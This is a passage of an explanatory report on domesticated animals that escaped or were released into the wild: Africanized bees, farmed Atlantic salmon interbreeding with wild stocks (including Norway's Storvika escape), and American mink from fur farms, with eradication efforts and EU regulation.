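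Recent accounts of the range are less precise. Scarpitta (2025), in *Introduzir abelhas e estabelecer novas relações*, says the bees are in every mainland American country except Chile, but Canada should be another exception if the climatic limit is real. Drumond and colleagues say the bees are still expanding, though they rely on a study from 2018. By 2011 the bees had reached most of the south-western United States and parts of Arkansas, Louisiana and Florida. They were slow to settle in the wetter south-east, where the winters are mild enough for them, so cold can't be the only constraint.

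The name "Africanized" also covers quite different bees. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico* (2025) found that Mexican bees differ clearly in their physical traits from bees of the African lineage, and attributed this to the small number of queens that founded the population. This founder effect was probably not severe, because each queen carried sperm from many drones, and Calfee and colleagues found that the African part of the genome was still highly diverse.

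### Deaths, lost hives and new methods

Africanized bees are easily provoked. After the same disturbance, they sting 4 to 10 times as often as European bees, and 10 to 30 times as many of them give chase, according to Moore and colleagues. As they spread over the decades, they killed more than 1,000 people and tens of thousands of domestic animals.

In Brazil, recorded attacks rose from 18,668 in 2021 to 34,252 in 2024, and 125 people died in each of the last two years. About one recorded attack in 270 is fatal. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so the yearly risk of death is well below one in a million. The risk is much higher for someone who disturbs a nest and can't run. Tethered or penned animals are also common victims. Brazilian researchers are developing an antivenom, which they tested at two hospitals from 2016 to 2018, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2025).

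The bees harmed beekeepers most in the first 15 years. Lenhart Schirmer, a beekeeper in southern Brazil, had 600 hives in 1967 and hoped to become one of the country's largest producers. He began wearing two sets of overalls over his clothes for protection, and in 1969 he sold everything. Many other beekeepers also gave up. People attacked wild colonies with water jets, flamethrowers and insecticide, at great expense and with no lasting effect.

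Researchers then tried to dilute the African ancestry. Between 1962 and 1964, the University of São Paulo gave beekeepers already-mated Italian queens. The colonies were gentler but made less honey, and some beekeepers replaced the Italian queens with Africanized ones. From 1964, the university sent unmated Italian queens instead, which mated with whatever drones were nearby. Researchers also bred bees with a defective sting, but beekeepers reportedly disliked the idea because harmless bees are easier to steal.

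Beekeepers adapted successfully by changing how they kept bees. They moved their hives away from houses and livestock and gave each hive its own stand, at least two metres from the next, so that opening one no longer roused the whole apiary. They also adopted bigger smokers, and comb with smaller cells to suit the smaller bee. Colonies seemed to become less defensive from the 1970s, though better handling may account for much of that.

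Brazil produced 67,300 tonnes of honey in 2024, more than 13 times as much as in the 1950s. In 2025 it exported 34,500 tonnes, worth $116.5 million. Africanized bees account for only part of the increase in production, since beekeeping also expanded into new regions and became more professional. But Africanized colonies forage for longer hours and suffer less from mites and disease, so keepers have good reasons to prefer them. In a sense Kerr's programme achieved its goal for honey, but it also caused harm that neither he nor the ministry had planned for. Kerr said in 1993 that it would have been better if no honey bees had come to the Americas, because Brazil could then have sold the honey of its native stingless bees.

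Beekeepers in the United States have mostly tried to keep their stock European. They replace queens every year with ones that mated in areas free of African drones. The industry trucks more than a million hives around the country to pollinate crops, and Africanized colonies sting more and lose more queens when people move them. Schneider and colleagues therefore doubted that American beekeepers could copy the Brazilian solution.

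### The gentle bees of Puerto Rico

Africanized bees reached Puerto Rico in 1994 and were as aggressive as those on the mainland. By 2006, after about 12 generations, they were roughly as gentle as European bees. *Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island* reports that they still had the small size and mite resistance of Africanized bees, so these traits can occur without fierce defence.

Avalos, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour*, sequenced the genomes of 30 drones from Puerto Rico, 30 Africanized drones from Mexico and 30 European drones from the United States. They found 164 markers, spread across the genome, where the Puerto Rican bees showed signs of recent natural selection and resembled European bees more than Mexican ones. At each marker, selection had made several existing variants more common, and hardly any had spread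 to every bee. This pattern, called a soft sweep, can arise quickly because it doesn't require a new mutation.

Avalos and colleagues did not find the genetic pattern they would expect under a simpler explanation, that the newcomers had mated with gentle European bees on the island. Overall, the island bees were genetically closest to the Africanized bees of Mexico, and many of the island bees' common variants were absent from the European sample. The researchers can't tell from this study which of the markers affect behaviour, and because they searched for European-like variants, they could have missed others.

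Avalos and colleagues suggest that people did much of the selecting. Puerto Rico is more densely populated than anywhere else in the Americas with Africanized bees, so residents would have found and destroyed a large share of the most aggressive colonies. The island also has few animals that raid bee nests, so gentle colonies lost little by defending themselves less. Nobody has tested these explanations directly, but they could explain why the result was different in Brazil, where people also destroyed many colonies. New swarms on the mainland could fly in from the surrounding countryside to replace the destroyed colonies, but few swarms can cross the sea to Puerto Rico.

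## Farmed salmon escapes and the genes of wild stocks

Escaped farm salmon rarely establish lasting populations of their own. They do most of their damage by breeding with wild salmon, which brings farmed genes into stocks adapted to particular rivers. *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon* calls this the best-documented case of introgression from any domesticated plant or animal.

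### Bred for growth, kept in nets

Atlantic salmon hatch in rivers, go to sea after a year or more and come back to breed, usually in the river where they hatched. Norwegians began farming them in the late 1960s. Breeders started with wild fish and have chosen the fastest growers as parents for about 13 generations, according to *Introgression from farmed escapees affects the full life cycle* (Bolstad and colleagues, 2021).

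Selection for growth seems to have changed behaviour too. McGinnity, Prodöhl and colleagues (2003), in *Fitness reduction and potential extinction of wild populations of Atlantic salmon*, cite evidence that farm salmon produce more growth hormone, behave more aggressively and react less to predators. These traits do a fish little harm in a pen, where food arrives daily and predators are rare, but they can be fatal in a river.

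Farmers hatch salmon in tanks on land and fatten them in open nets in the sea. Norway's nets hold about 450 million salmon, roughly a thousand for every wild one. Fish escape when storms damage pens, when nets tear, and during routine handling. In the early 2000s, about two million escaped each year around the North Atlantic, equal to half the wild salmon there before the fishing season. One storm in the Faroes released 600,000 in 2002. *A common garden design reveals population‐specific variability in potential impacts of hybridization* points out that reported numbers are probably too low, because many escapes go unreported.

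Some escaped salmon swim up rivers when they mature. *Single nucleotide polymorphisms to discriminate different classes of hybrid* reports that they made up an average of 21 per cent of the fish sampled on Norwegian spawning grounds between 1989 and 2006. *Assessing risks of invasion through gamete performance* found that the sperm and eggs of farmed salmon work as well as those of wild salmon, so nothing at fertilisation stops the two from interbreeding.

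Escapees also mate with each other. Wringe and colleagues (2018), in *Extensive hybridization following a large escape of domesticated Atlantic salmon*, tested young salmon after a large escape in the north-west Atlantic. In 17 of 18 rivers they found hybrids or the offspring of two farm parents, which together made up 27 per cent of the sample. Both became scarcer as the fish aged. African bees in the Americas, by contrast, founded colonies that outgrew the European ones.

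### Two experiments over a whole life

Fleming and colleagues (2000), in *Lifetime success and interactions of farm salmon invading a native population*, released mature farm and wild salmon into the River Imsa in Norway and kept other salmon out. They then followed the offspring until they returned from the sea as adults. The farm fish had less than a third of the breeding success of the wild ones. Farm males bred especially poorly, so most hybrids had a farm mother and a wild father. From one adult generation to the next, farm salmon had 16 per cent of the wild fish's reproductive success. The invasion also cut the number of young salmon leaving the river by more than 30 per cent.

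McGinnity and colleagues removed the effect of mating behaviour by starting with fertilised eggs. They worked in the Burrishoole river system in western Ireland, where traps catch fish moving upstream and downstream. In 1993, 1994 and 1998 they planted about 123,000 eggs from wild, farm and hybrid families in one small river, and later used DNA to identify each young fish's parents. Too few of these fish would have returned from the sea to give a result, so the team studied the marine stage by tagging and releasing about 36,000 hatchery-reared young fish from the same groups.

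Multiplying a group's relative survival at each stage gives an estimate of its lifetime success. Compared with wild salmon, farm salmon scored 0.79 as fertilised eggs, 0.41 in the river and 0.07 at sea, which gives a lifetime success of about 0.02, or 2 per cent of the wild figure. The sea figure allows for the larger number of eggs that older, bigger females carry.

| Parents | Success relative to wild, if displaced young survive | If displaced young die |
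|---|---|---|
| Wild × wild | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid × wild | 89% | 100% |
| Wild mother × farm father | 42% | 58% |
| Farm mother × wild father | 27% | 33% |
| Hybrid × hybrid | at most 34% | at most 63% |
| Hybrid × farm | 31% | 62% |
| Farm × farm | 2% | 4% |

The two columns differ because the farm and hybrid young grew faster and pushed the smaller wild ones downstream. Burrishoole had unoccupied habitat downstream, so the displaced fish could survive there. In a full river they would die, and the farm and hybrid fish would look better by comparison while the river produced fewer wild salmon. A median of 68 per cent of eggs from crosses between two hybrids also died early, against 3 per cent of wild eggs. McGinnity and colleagues think the second round of mixing broke up combinations of genes that work well together.

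These results explain why separate feral populations are unlikely. If wild salmon are only replacing themselves, a pure farm line with 2 per cent of their success shrinks by 98 per cent in a generation. Hybrids do much better, and one more cross with a wild fish removes most of the disadvantage, so farmed genes can persist in wild stocks even though a pure farm line can't.

Skaala and colleagues (2019), in *An extensive common‐garden study with domesticated and wild Atlantic salmon*, estimated that farm fish in another Norwegian river had 21 or 30 per cent of the lifetime success of wild fish, depending on the data used. They warn against comparing these figures directly with the Imsa result, which starts with spawning adults and depends heavily on the farm fish's poor mating. The experiments also gave different results for survival at sea, where Fleming's team found no difference between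 farm and wild fish. The two teams used different farm strains, which may partly explain this. Farm fish clearly did worse in all three rivers, though how much worse is uncertain.

### Farmed ancestry in Norwegian rivers

*Widespread genetic introgression of escaped farmed Atlantic salmon in wild salmon populations* (Karlsson and colleagues, 2016) estimated farmed ancestry in Norway's wild salmon using genetic markers that differ between farmed and wild fish. Across the 109 rivers with enough adult samples, the average was 6.4 per cent. Half of the rivers had 2.3 per cent or less, and the highest figure was 42 per cent.

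The latest official assessment came out in August 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Gener fra oppdrettslaks funnet i to av tre bestander av villaks* reports that researchers analysed 73,522 salmon that had grown up in the wild and found farmed ancestry in two-thirds of the populations. The trend, if any, was a slight improvement. Two protected rivers, the Lærdalselva and the Repparfjordelva, rose from "very poor" to "poor".

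The two-thirds figure includes populations with very different degrees of genetic change. *Genetisk påvirkning fra rømt oppdrettslaks på ville laksebestander* (Diserud, 2023) graded 239 populations in an earlier round. Of these, 80 had no observed change, 69 had weak signs of change, 22 had moderate changes and 68 had large changes. Researchers had therefore established moderate or large changes in 38 per cent of the populations.

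How much farmed ancestry a wild stock takes in depends heavily on how many wild fish the river has. Glover and colleagues (2013), in *Atlantic salmon populations invaded by farmed escapees*, found that the number of escapees only partly explained the amount of farmed ancestry in a river, and suggested that dense wild stocks take in fewer farmed genes. Farm fish compete poorly for mates and nest sites, so they breed most successfully where there are few wild fish. A stock that overfishing or disease has already reduced is therefore likely to take in more farmed genes, which may reduce it further.

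Farmed ancestry also changes how wild-born salmon grow. Bolstad and colleagues examined scales, which record a fish's growth much as tree rings do, from more than 6,900 adults in 105 rivers. Salmon with more farmed ancestry grew faster throughout life, went to sea younger, and matured younger. In 2017, Bolstad's team had found altered size and age at maturity in 62 populations. Age at maturity matters because a female that stays at sea longer carries more eggs but is more likely to die before laying them. At Burrishoole, females that stayed at sea for two winters had about 2.3 times as many eggs as those that stayed for one.

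The direction of the change varies by location. The farm strain at Burrishoole matured later than the local fish, nearly all of which return after one winter at sea. The average effect on a whole population is small when farmed ancestry is only 5 to 10 per cent.

### What repeated escapes add up to

A river can receive new escapees every year. Suppose that a share m of the spawners are escapees, each with a success of w compared with a wild-born fish, and that the wild-born spawners have a farmed ancestry of q. In the next generation, farmed ancestry becomes

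(mw + (1 − m)q) / (mw + 1 − m).

Take m = 0.1 and w = 0.3, which is close to the breeding success at Imsa. Of every 100 spawners, ten are escapees, but they leave only as many young as three wild-born fish would. The other 90 count in full, so the farmed share after one generation is 3/93, or 3.2 per cent. After the second it is 6.3 per cent. The wild share shrinks by the same factor each time, so after n generations farmed ancestry is

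1 − (90/93)^n.

The formula gives 28 per cent farmed ancestry after ten generations. The share passes one-half after 22 generations and keeps rising, because nothing in the formula removes farmed ancestry. Salmon at Burrishoole that return after one winter at sea have a generation time of about four years, so ten generations take about 40 years.

The value of w is open to argument. Fish Farming Expert's *Hatchery-raised salmon 'don't boost wild numbers'* describes a later Burrishoole study in which captive-bred salmon had 36 per cent of the lifetime success of wild-bred ones, though the captive-bred group included fish released for restocking. Using the adult-to-adult figure from Imsa, 0.16, lowers the ten-generation result to 16 per cent. The Imsa figure includes early deaths among the escapees' own young, but the formula still gives later descendants the same survival rate as pure wild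 fish.

*Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon* (Wacker et al., 2021) followed two year classes in Norway's River Alta and found that young fish with farmed ancestry died sooner than wild ones. As a result, farmed ancestry fell by 64 per cent in one year class and 37 per cent in the other between hatching and age two. If such selection removes a share s of the farmed ancestry in each generation before the fish breed, the result of the first formula must be multiplied by (1 − s). With s = 0.37, m = 0.1 and w = 0.3, farmed ancestry levels off at about 5 per cent, where new escapees add as much as selection removes.

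That is probably too optimistic for a river with a long history of escapes. Selection is most effective against first-generation hybrids, which carry all their farmed genes together. A fish with one farmed grandparent has a much smaller handicap, so s should fall as the genes spread out. In a more detailed simulation, reported in *Modelling the Consequences of Domestication‐Introgression in Wild Populations Using Genetic Markers*, farmed ancestry reached 5 to 10 per cent only after escapees had made up 10 to 25 per cent of the fish on the spawning grounds for 20 to 50 years. Karlsson's average of 6.4 per cent is within that range and well below 28 per cent, though the worst rivers exceed both.

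Selection lowers farmed ancestry by killing the fish that carry it, and those deaths matter in a declining stock. The later Burrishoole study found that the river produced far fewer salmon per spawner in years when more of the spawners were captive-bred. A genetic survey can therefore find little farmed ancestry in a river that is still losing fish because of each new escape.

### The Storvika escape

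On 9 February 2025, during a storm in Troms, northern Norway, the walkway and handrail of a pen at a Mowi salmon farm went under water, and fish could swim out over the top. Mowi later estimated that 27,800 salmon had escaped, averaging 5.5 kilograms each. *Rømmingshendelse fra Mowi’s lokalitet 23005 Storvika V* (Kanstad-Hanssen, Florø-Larsen and Jamtfall, 2026), a report that Mowi commissioned from the consultancy DNV, describes the attempt to recapture them.

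The Directorate of Fisheries ordered a search at sea three days later. Hired boats caught 1,153 salmon by 10 March, and a second search in April caught 31 more. The combined catch was about 4 per cent of the escapees.

The Directorate then ordered Mowi to monitor 20 rivers and remove farmed salmon before the autumn spawning. Divers drifted downstream counting salmon and harpooned the ones they recognised as farmed. Cameras and traps covered some rivers, and anglers sent in scales from their catches. In all, people removed 297 farmed salmon, 233 by ordinary angling and 46 by harpoon. DNA tracing matched 97 per cent of the samples to the Storvika farm.

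A few rivers had received most of the fish. In the Salangen system, about 28 per cent of the salmon were escapees before removal and 3 per cent or less afterwards. The first figure is fairly reliable because the divers' counts and the anglers' catches produced nearly the same estimate. In the small Storelva at Gratangsbotn, removal cut the share from 24 per cent to zero. But in the Grasmyr system the water was too murky for diving, and the escapees, about 7 per cent of the salmon, stayed to spawn. The Laukhelle system has so many lakes that nobody could estimate how many escapees remained.

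Removal from rivers thus worked far better than recapture at sea, though about 95 per cent of the escaped fish were never caught. The removal teams also had months to prepare before spawning. By contrast, Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's Institute of Marine Research, notes that routine removal usually comes a year after monitors find many escapees in a river, when those fish may already have bred. After another escape, Scandinavian Nature Surveillance (2025) found 5.2 per cent escapees in the River Driva, but its divers could not remove them because the water stayed high all autumn.

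In May 2026 Mowi discovered another loss, of roughly 14,500 salmon, at a Nordland farm with a damaged net. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Rundt 58 tonn laks forsvant fra anlegg i Nordland* reports that the Directorate ordered monitoring and removal in ten rivers.

### Sterile fish and closed pens

If farm salmon were sterile, they could escape without passing on their genes. The established way to sterilise them is to put newly fertilised eggs under high pressure, which makes each egg keep a third set of chromosomes. These "triploid" females produce hardly any eggs. But triploid males can still court, and Fjelldal and colleagues (2014) showed that they will spawn with wild females, whose eggs then die. Farmers can avoid this by stocking only females.

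The treatment has to work on nearly every egg. If it failed in 1 per cent of them, an escape the size of Storvika would still release 278 fertile salmon. Farmers object mainly to the treatment's effects on the fish. In Norwegian trials, triploids had more deformities, cataracts and skin ulcers than ordinary salmon, and coped badly with warm water low in oxygen. These are serious welfare problems as well as commercial ones.

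Gene editing might make salmon sterile without giving them extra chromosomes. Wargelius and colleagues (2016) disabled a gene called *dnd*, which salmon embryos need to form the cells that later become eggs and sperm, and the fish grew up without those cells. Breeders would still need fertile parents, so researchers have since injected embryos with the disabled gene's product to restore fertility for one generation. Commercial use would also need approval from regulators and acceptance by consumers. Sterile fish can still carry parasites and disease to wild ones.

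Closed pens, which float in the sea or stand on land, have solid walls instead of nets. They also help keep out salmon lice, a parasite that harms both farmed and wild fish. Farmers object to the cost of building them and pumping water through them. Solid walls don't guarantee containment. Hatcheries use tanks, but NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, found escaped young salmon near hatcheries in western Norway in its 2024–25 survey. It found fewer than in 2015 and 2017, and attributes the drop to stricter technical rules and more attention to escapes.

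### Who pays, and what the industry disputes

Norway's Aquaculture Act requires farms to operate in an environmentally responsible way (Moberg 2025, *Rømt oppdrettslaks*), and the Directorate can order a company to search for its escaped fish and remove them from rivers. A company that pays for each escape has a reason to maintain its nets, but also a reason not to report a loss. DNA tracing makes unreported escapes less of a problem by helping to identify the owner of the fish, which is much harder to do for feral pigs. In the Storvika case, a laboratory compared escaped fish with the parent stock of four breeding companies at nearly 70,000 genetic markers.

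The industry also pays for removal collectively through a body called OURO. According to Havforskningsinstituttet, OURO gave 500,000 kroner in 2025 to a field station that removes escapees and studies selection against farmed genes. In Scotland, a scheme to penalise farmers for escapes began in October 2026. Baynes (2026) found in *New salmon farmers scheme condemned as “greenwashing opportunity”* that the industry controls the scheme, so farmers judge their own failures.

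Norwegian producers dispute some of the science behind stricter rules. Their trade association, Sjømat Norge, commissioned Nofima's *Omfang og effect av innkryssing av rømt oppdrettslaks i norsk villaks* (2023), a critique of the government's scientific advisers on salmon. The report argues that some of the advisers' claims lack adequate support, and that the relationship between different measures of introgression changes with new interbreeding and natural selection. The second point is sound, since a genetic marker of farmed ancestry can persist in a river after selection has removed the harmful genes that came with it.

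Producers can also cite SalmonBusiness' *Norway*, which reports that most of the 215 rivers surveyed in 2025 had low shares of escapees, with Troms the main exception because of the Storvika escape. But a small stock near a damaged pen can still be at risk when the national average is low. NINA, the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research, concludes that distance from farms and a large wild population both help protect wild salmon from farmed genes, but that no wild population in Norway is fully protected.

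## American mink: fur farm escapes and activist releases

American mink have founded lasting wild populations, which escaped salmon rarely do. The species is a semi-aquatic predator from North America that fur farmers brought to Europe in the 1920s. It now lives in at least 28 European countries, according to *How Selective Breeding Has Changed the Morphology of the American Mink*. Mink were breeding in the wild decades before animal-rights activists, whom people often blame for these populations, began opening cages on some fur farms.

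### How mink got out

Danes began farming mink in the mid-1920s, and farms opened in Britain and Poland before the end of the decade. Some animals escaped through gaps in cages and fences. Others got loose when the Second World War wrecked farms. In the Soviet Union, people released mink to create wild stocks that hunters could trap for fur.

*Aliens attack* (Niemczynowicz, Brzeziński and Zalewski, 2011) dates the first introductions of American mink into the wild in Europe to the 1930s. The *National framework for action towards the eradication of American mink in England* (2026) gives 1956 as the year mink were first found breeding wild in Britain. *The possible impact of escaped captive American mink (Neogale vison)* (Andersen, Rørbæk and colleagues, 2023) dates the first records of feral mink in Denmark to the 1950s as well. According to *Expansion and population dynamics of a non-native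 invasive species* (Zalewski, Brzeziński and colleagues, 2018), a population began to establish itself in Poland only in the early 1980s, from mink that escaped Polish farms and others that crossed the border from Lithuania and Belarus.

Activist raids may have added to wild mink populations in Britain and Denmark, but they can't have started them. The Animal Liberation Front, the network behind the best-known British raids, formed in 1976, twenty years after mink were first recorded breeding in the wild in Britain. The Los Angeles Times' *Animal Front Strikes Again, Freeing Minks* reports that the group freed about 1,000 mink from a farm at Ringwood in Hampshire in the 1980s. After another raid in Essex, the mink came back hungry within 24 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elegant British rodents prefer food to freedom*.

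### How many wild mink were born on farms

A wild population that began with escapes may still depend on new ones. Denmark is the best place to study this, because in 2000 it had 2,392 mink farms, the highest concentration in the world. Hammershøj (2004), in *Population ecology of free-ranging American mink Mustela vison in Denmark*, used the animals' diet to work out where they had grown up. Farm feed contained a lot of sea fish, which leaves a different ratio of carbon isotopes in the body from the prey a mink catches inland. A permanent tooth preserves the ratio from the animal's youth, while a claw keeps growing and reflects its recent diet. If both had the farm ratio, the mink had escaped within about the past two months. If only the teeth had it, the mink had been out for longer. If neither had it, the mink had probably been born in the wild.

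Of 213 trapped mink, 47 per cent were recent escapees, 31 per cent had escaped earlier and 21 per cent were wild. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite this result as showing that 80 per cent had "recently" escaped, when two-fifths of the farm-born animals had escaped earlier.

Pagh, Pertoldi and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for the identification of farm escapees in feral mink (Neovison vison)*, question the isotope method because wild mink also eat sea fish, especially around harbours, which would make some wild-born animals look like escapees. This diet probably didn't distort the result much, since Hammershøj found no sea fish in the guts of the trapped mink, and a DNA test put 93 per cent of the animals it covered in the same category as the isotope method did.

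Pagh's team used body length instead. Breeders have selected farm mink for size because longer pelts sell for more. Farm males averaged 52 centimetres without the tail, compared with about 43 for males born in the wild. The team also checked the teeth for fluorescent bands left by tetracycline, an antibiotic that some farms put in feed.

| Method | Place and period | Mink tested | Share born on farms |
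|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon isotopes (Hammershøj) | North-west Jutland and Bornholm, 1998–2001 | 213 | 78% |
| DNA (Hammershøj) | Same areas | 86 | 86% |
| Body length (Pagh and colleagues) | Denmark except Bornholm, 2014–2018 | 234 | 28% of males, 22% of females |
| Body length (Pagh and colleagues) | Bornholm, 2014–2018 | 133 | One animal |
| Antibiotic mark (Pagh and colleagues) | Denmark except Bornholm, 2018 | 125 | 22% |

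Five of the 125 mink in the last row, or 4 per cent, had the mark. Only about 21 per cent of farms used the drug in 2017, so the total share born on farms should be about 4 / 0.21, or 19 per cent. The true figure should be slightly higher because the test misses some treated animals.

The farm-born share seems to have fallen sharply since 2000, though the samples came from different places and the estimates based on body length are minimums. Pagh and colleagues counted a mink as an escapee only if its length was at least 20 times as probable for a farm animal as for a wild one. Twenty-seven of the 95 males from outside Bornholm met this threshold. Another 24 were closer in length to the farm group than to the wild group, so the true share among males could be as high as 54 per cent.

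None of these methods can distinguish mink that escaped on their own from mink that activists released, but geography is more helpful. Danish hunters killed the most mink where farms were most common. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes Polish research in which the share of escapees among feral mink matched the size of the breeding stock in each district. Steady escapes from many farms would produce that pattern, whereas a raid releases many animals around one farm.

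In Poland, the origin of feral mink also varies by region. *Genetic variability of feral and ranch American mink Neovison vison in Poland* (Michalska-Parda, Brzeziński and colleagues, 2009) compared 182 farm mink with 87 feral mink from the north-east and found less genetic variety in the feral animals, which is consistent with a fairly small number of founders. *MtDNA origin of mink in Poland* (2019) cites Zalewski's earlier genetic work as evidence that colonisation began mainly with immigrants from Belarus, along with some mink from farms. Farm escapees seem to have mattered more in the west.

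### Whether wild mink need the farms

Denmark closed its mink farms after the coronavirus spread through them in 2020, which ended nearly all new escapes. Andersen and colleagues simulated what would happen next, using the ages and litter sizes of mink that hunters had killed. Without escapees, the simulated populations of Jutland and Zealand died out within 15 to 30 years. They conclude that Bornholm's mink would hold steady, but in their baseline runs that population also died out, after about 60 years on average. All these forecasts assume that hunters keep killing mink at the current rate.

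*Estimation of the Age and Reproductive Performance of Wild-Born and Escaped Mink*, a 2021 study, concluded that Denmark's wild-born mink were sustaining themselves. Hammershøj raised the surprising possibility that closing the farms could help a feral population establish itself. Escapees breed with wild-born mink and may keep them from adapting to life in the wild, much as farmed salmon do when they breed with wild stocks. Hunters' yearly catch fell from nearly 8,000 mink in 2000 to 768 in the 2021–22 season. Most of the drop came before the farms closed, so it doesn't yet show which forecast is right.

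### The New Forest raid of 1998

On the weekend of 8–9 August 1998, activists cut the fence and smashed the cages at Crow Hill Farm, near Ringwood, on the edge of the New Forest. The Independent reported that of 6,000 mink, about 4,000 ran and 2,000 stayed. A week later, it estimated that around 2,000 were still at large and 1,000 had returned or been caught, which leaves about 1,000 dead. Activists then cut the fence again and let out roughly 500 more.

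Animal People's *ALF & fur* (1998) reported in September that people had shot or trapped another 2,000. If none of these were included in the earlier deaths, hardly any mink can have survived, but the counts are too rough to add together reliably. Danish research offers another way to estimate the survivors. Pagh and colleagues cite a finding that an escaped mink has a 25 per cent chance of surviving its first three months. At that rate, about 500 of the 2,000 would have survived until November, or fewer if the cull around the farm killed more than Danish hunters usually do.

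Robin Webb, the Animal Liberation Front's spokesman, defended the raid in a news report that Snopes reproduces, arguing that the mink that people were shooting would have died anyway if they had stayed on the farm. The group also wanted a change in the law. In July a junior minister, Elliot Morley, had told Parliament that he intended to close the country's remaining mink farms, but no bill had followed. Farmers Weekly's *Activists warn of more fur farm attacks* (1998) reports that a spokesman expressed "bitter disappointment" at the delay and promised more raids.

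Webb's argument is reasonable for the mink themselves, since a farm mink is killed in the pelting season unless the farmer keeps it for breeding. But it leaves out the animals that the mink ate, including a caged owl and kestrel at a nearby sanctuary. Comerford (1998), in *Freed mink bring death to a forest*, reported that the RSPCA, Britain's main animal welfare charity, condemned the release because it expected the mink to starve, and many probably did. However, Hammershøj found that farm mink that stay alive for two months then survive as well as wild-born ones, so a raid can kill most of the animals it frees and still add to the wild population.

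Parliament banned fur farming in 2000. It is hard to say whether the raid hastened the ban, because the government had already promised one.

### Voles, ground-nesting birds and the European mink

Water voles escape most predators by diving or running into their burrows, but a female mink is slim enough to follow them in. The Broads Authority's *Mink trapping helps rare water-vole populations recover in the Broads* attributes a 90 per cent decline in Britain's water voles to mink. Habitat loss probably caused some of that decline, though the English framework also treats mink as by far the most important cause.

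Pagh and colleagues describe a study on Finnish islands in which bank voles and field voles declined significantly when mink arrived, then recovered after people removed the mink. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because a change in weather or vegetation would be unlikely to reverse just when the mink disappeared. Several other studies, one of them Danish, found no significant effect on prey, so the damage depends on where the mink live and what else they can eat.

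Mink also raid the nests of birds that breed on the ground. Seabird colonies are especially vulnerable, and Ireland's National Parks and Wildlife Service names the curlew and the corncrake among the rare species at risk.

The endangered European mink uses much the same habitat and food as the American mink, and many biologists think competition is one reason the European species has disappeared from much of its range. Disease may also contribute. Hammershøj cites a Spanish study that found antibodies to the Aleutian disease virus, which also infects farmed mink, in three of nine European mink. The sample was very small, and antibodies show only that an animal has been exposed to the virus.

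### Rafts, smart traps and missing mates

For decades British conservationists trapped mink along particular rivers, but mink from elsewhere moved in when the money ran out. In the 1990s the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, a research charity, introduced a raft with a tunnel on top and a pad of damp clay inside it. Mink like to explore tunnels and leave footprints in the clay, so trappers need to set traps only where mink have recently passed.

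The mink in the Outer Hebrides, off western Scotland, came from fur farms that opened there in the 1950s. Between 2001 and 2006, a team removed them from the Uists, the southern islands of the chain, using cage traps and dogs trained to find breeding dens. The team caught 228 mink in 100,824 trap nights, a trap night being one trap set for one night. The project then moved north to Lewis and Harris. By the late 2010s it had caught 2,198 mink, but in the last 18 months of that period it caught only two females, neither of them breeding, and a few males.

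*Achieving large scale, long-term invasive American mink control in northern Scotland*, by Lambin, Horrill and Raynor, describes a volunteer network that grew over 15 years to cover 29,000 square kilometres, although its grants rarely lasted more than five years. The network aimed to control mink, while a trial in Norfolk and Suffolk aimed to eradicate them on the mainland, where they could move in from neighbouring areas.

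The trial placed cage traps on rafts and baited them with scent from mink glands. When a trap's door closed, an electronic device alerted a volunteer, who humanely killed any mink and released any other animal. The trial used 441 traps, according to Ethical Markets' *‘Smart’ Trap Trial Raises Hopes American Mink Can Be Driven From UK*. More traps covered a surrounding belt at least 60 kilometres wide to catch mink entering the area.

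Martin and Baker (2026), in *Landscape-scale eradication of American mink*, report that trapping cleared mink from 5,853 square kilometres within three years, apart from occasional newcomers. The number caught per 1,000 trap nights, which tracks how many mink are left, fell by 73 to 100 per cent a year. At the slowest rate, 100 mink would become 27 after one year, seven after two and two after three.

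The last mink were easier to get rid of than the last goats on Santiago, because they stopped breeding. None of the final ten females caught in summer showed signs of pregnancy or suckling young. Trappers were catching hardly any males by then, and a female is receptive for only a short time each year, so Martin and Baker think the females failed to meet a mate. Goats seek each other out, but a population of solitary animals can die out because too few are left to find mates.

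The three-year figure makes the eradication look somewhat faster than it was, since less intensive trapping had already cut the population over many years. The National Biodiversity Network also published an announcement that nobody had previously eradicated mink from any part of Britain, which seems to leave out the Uists. Still, the English result is more impressive because the Uists are islands, while the cleared area in England has no sea on its western and southern sides.

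The framework published in January 2026 sets a goal of clearing mink from England by 2035. It describes coordinated trapping across ten adjoining counties. Seven more were expected to have full coverage by the end of 2025, and another 25 had patchier trapping. There is no central fund, and Wales and Scotland would have to clear their mink too, or animals would keep crossing into England. England has had no mink farms for more than twenty years, so no new animals are escaping from them.

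### European law and the fur industry's case

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1422* added the American mink to the EU's list of invasive species, with effect from 7 August 2027. From then, member states must prohibit breeding, keeping, selling, transporting and releasing mink, according to Agriland's *EU adds American mink to list of invasive species*. About six million mink were still on EU farms in July 2025, in countries including Spain, Poland, Greece and Finland.

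Farms could continue under permit. EU Reporter's *Alien species* quotes campaigners who said that negotiators had put a permit system into the original invasive-species law under pressure from mink farmers. The Commission delayed the listing so that governments would have time to apply for permits, and Finland planned to apply. In a parliamentary question, *Finland’s derogation for mink fur farming and the ban on fur farming*, the Green MEP Ohisalo (2025) objected that an applicant must show a compelling public interest and that an unprofitable industry can't do so.

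Denmark's previous government had also decided to apply, but its successor dropped the application in October 2026. The seven mink farms left in the country in August 2026 have until August 2029 to close, according to the nature and animal welfare ministry's announcement *Danmark søger ikke om en særordning for mink* (Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd, 2026).

More than 1.5 million people signed a petition for a separate proposal, a ban on all fur farming, and the Commission had promised an answer by March 2026. The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026) describes a leaked draft in favour of welfare standards for each species, which cited the economic cost to regions that still produce fur. In late September the Commission had still not decided. Diplomats quoted in Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau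 pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) attributed the delay to a disagreement between the president's office and the commissioner for animal welfare.

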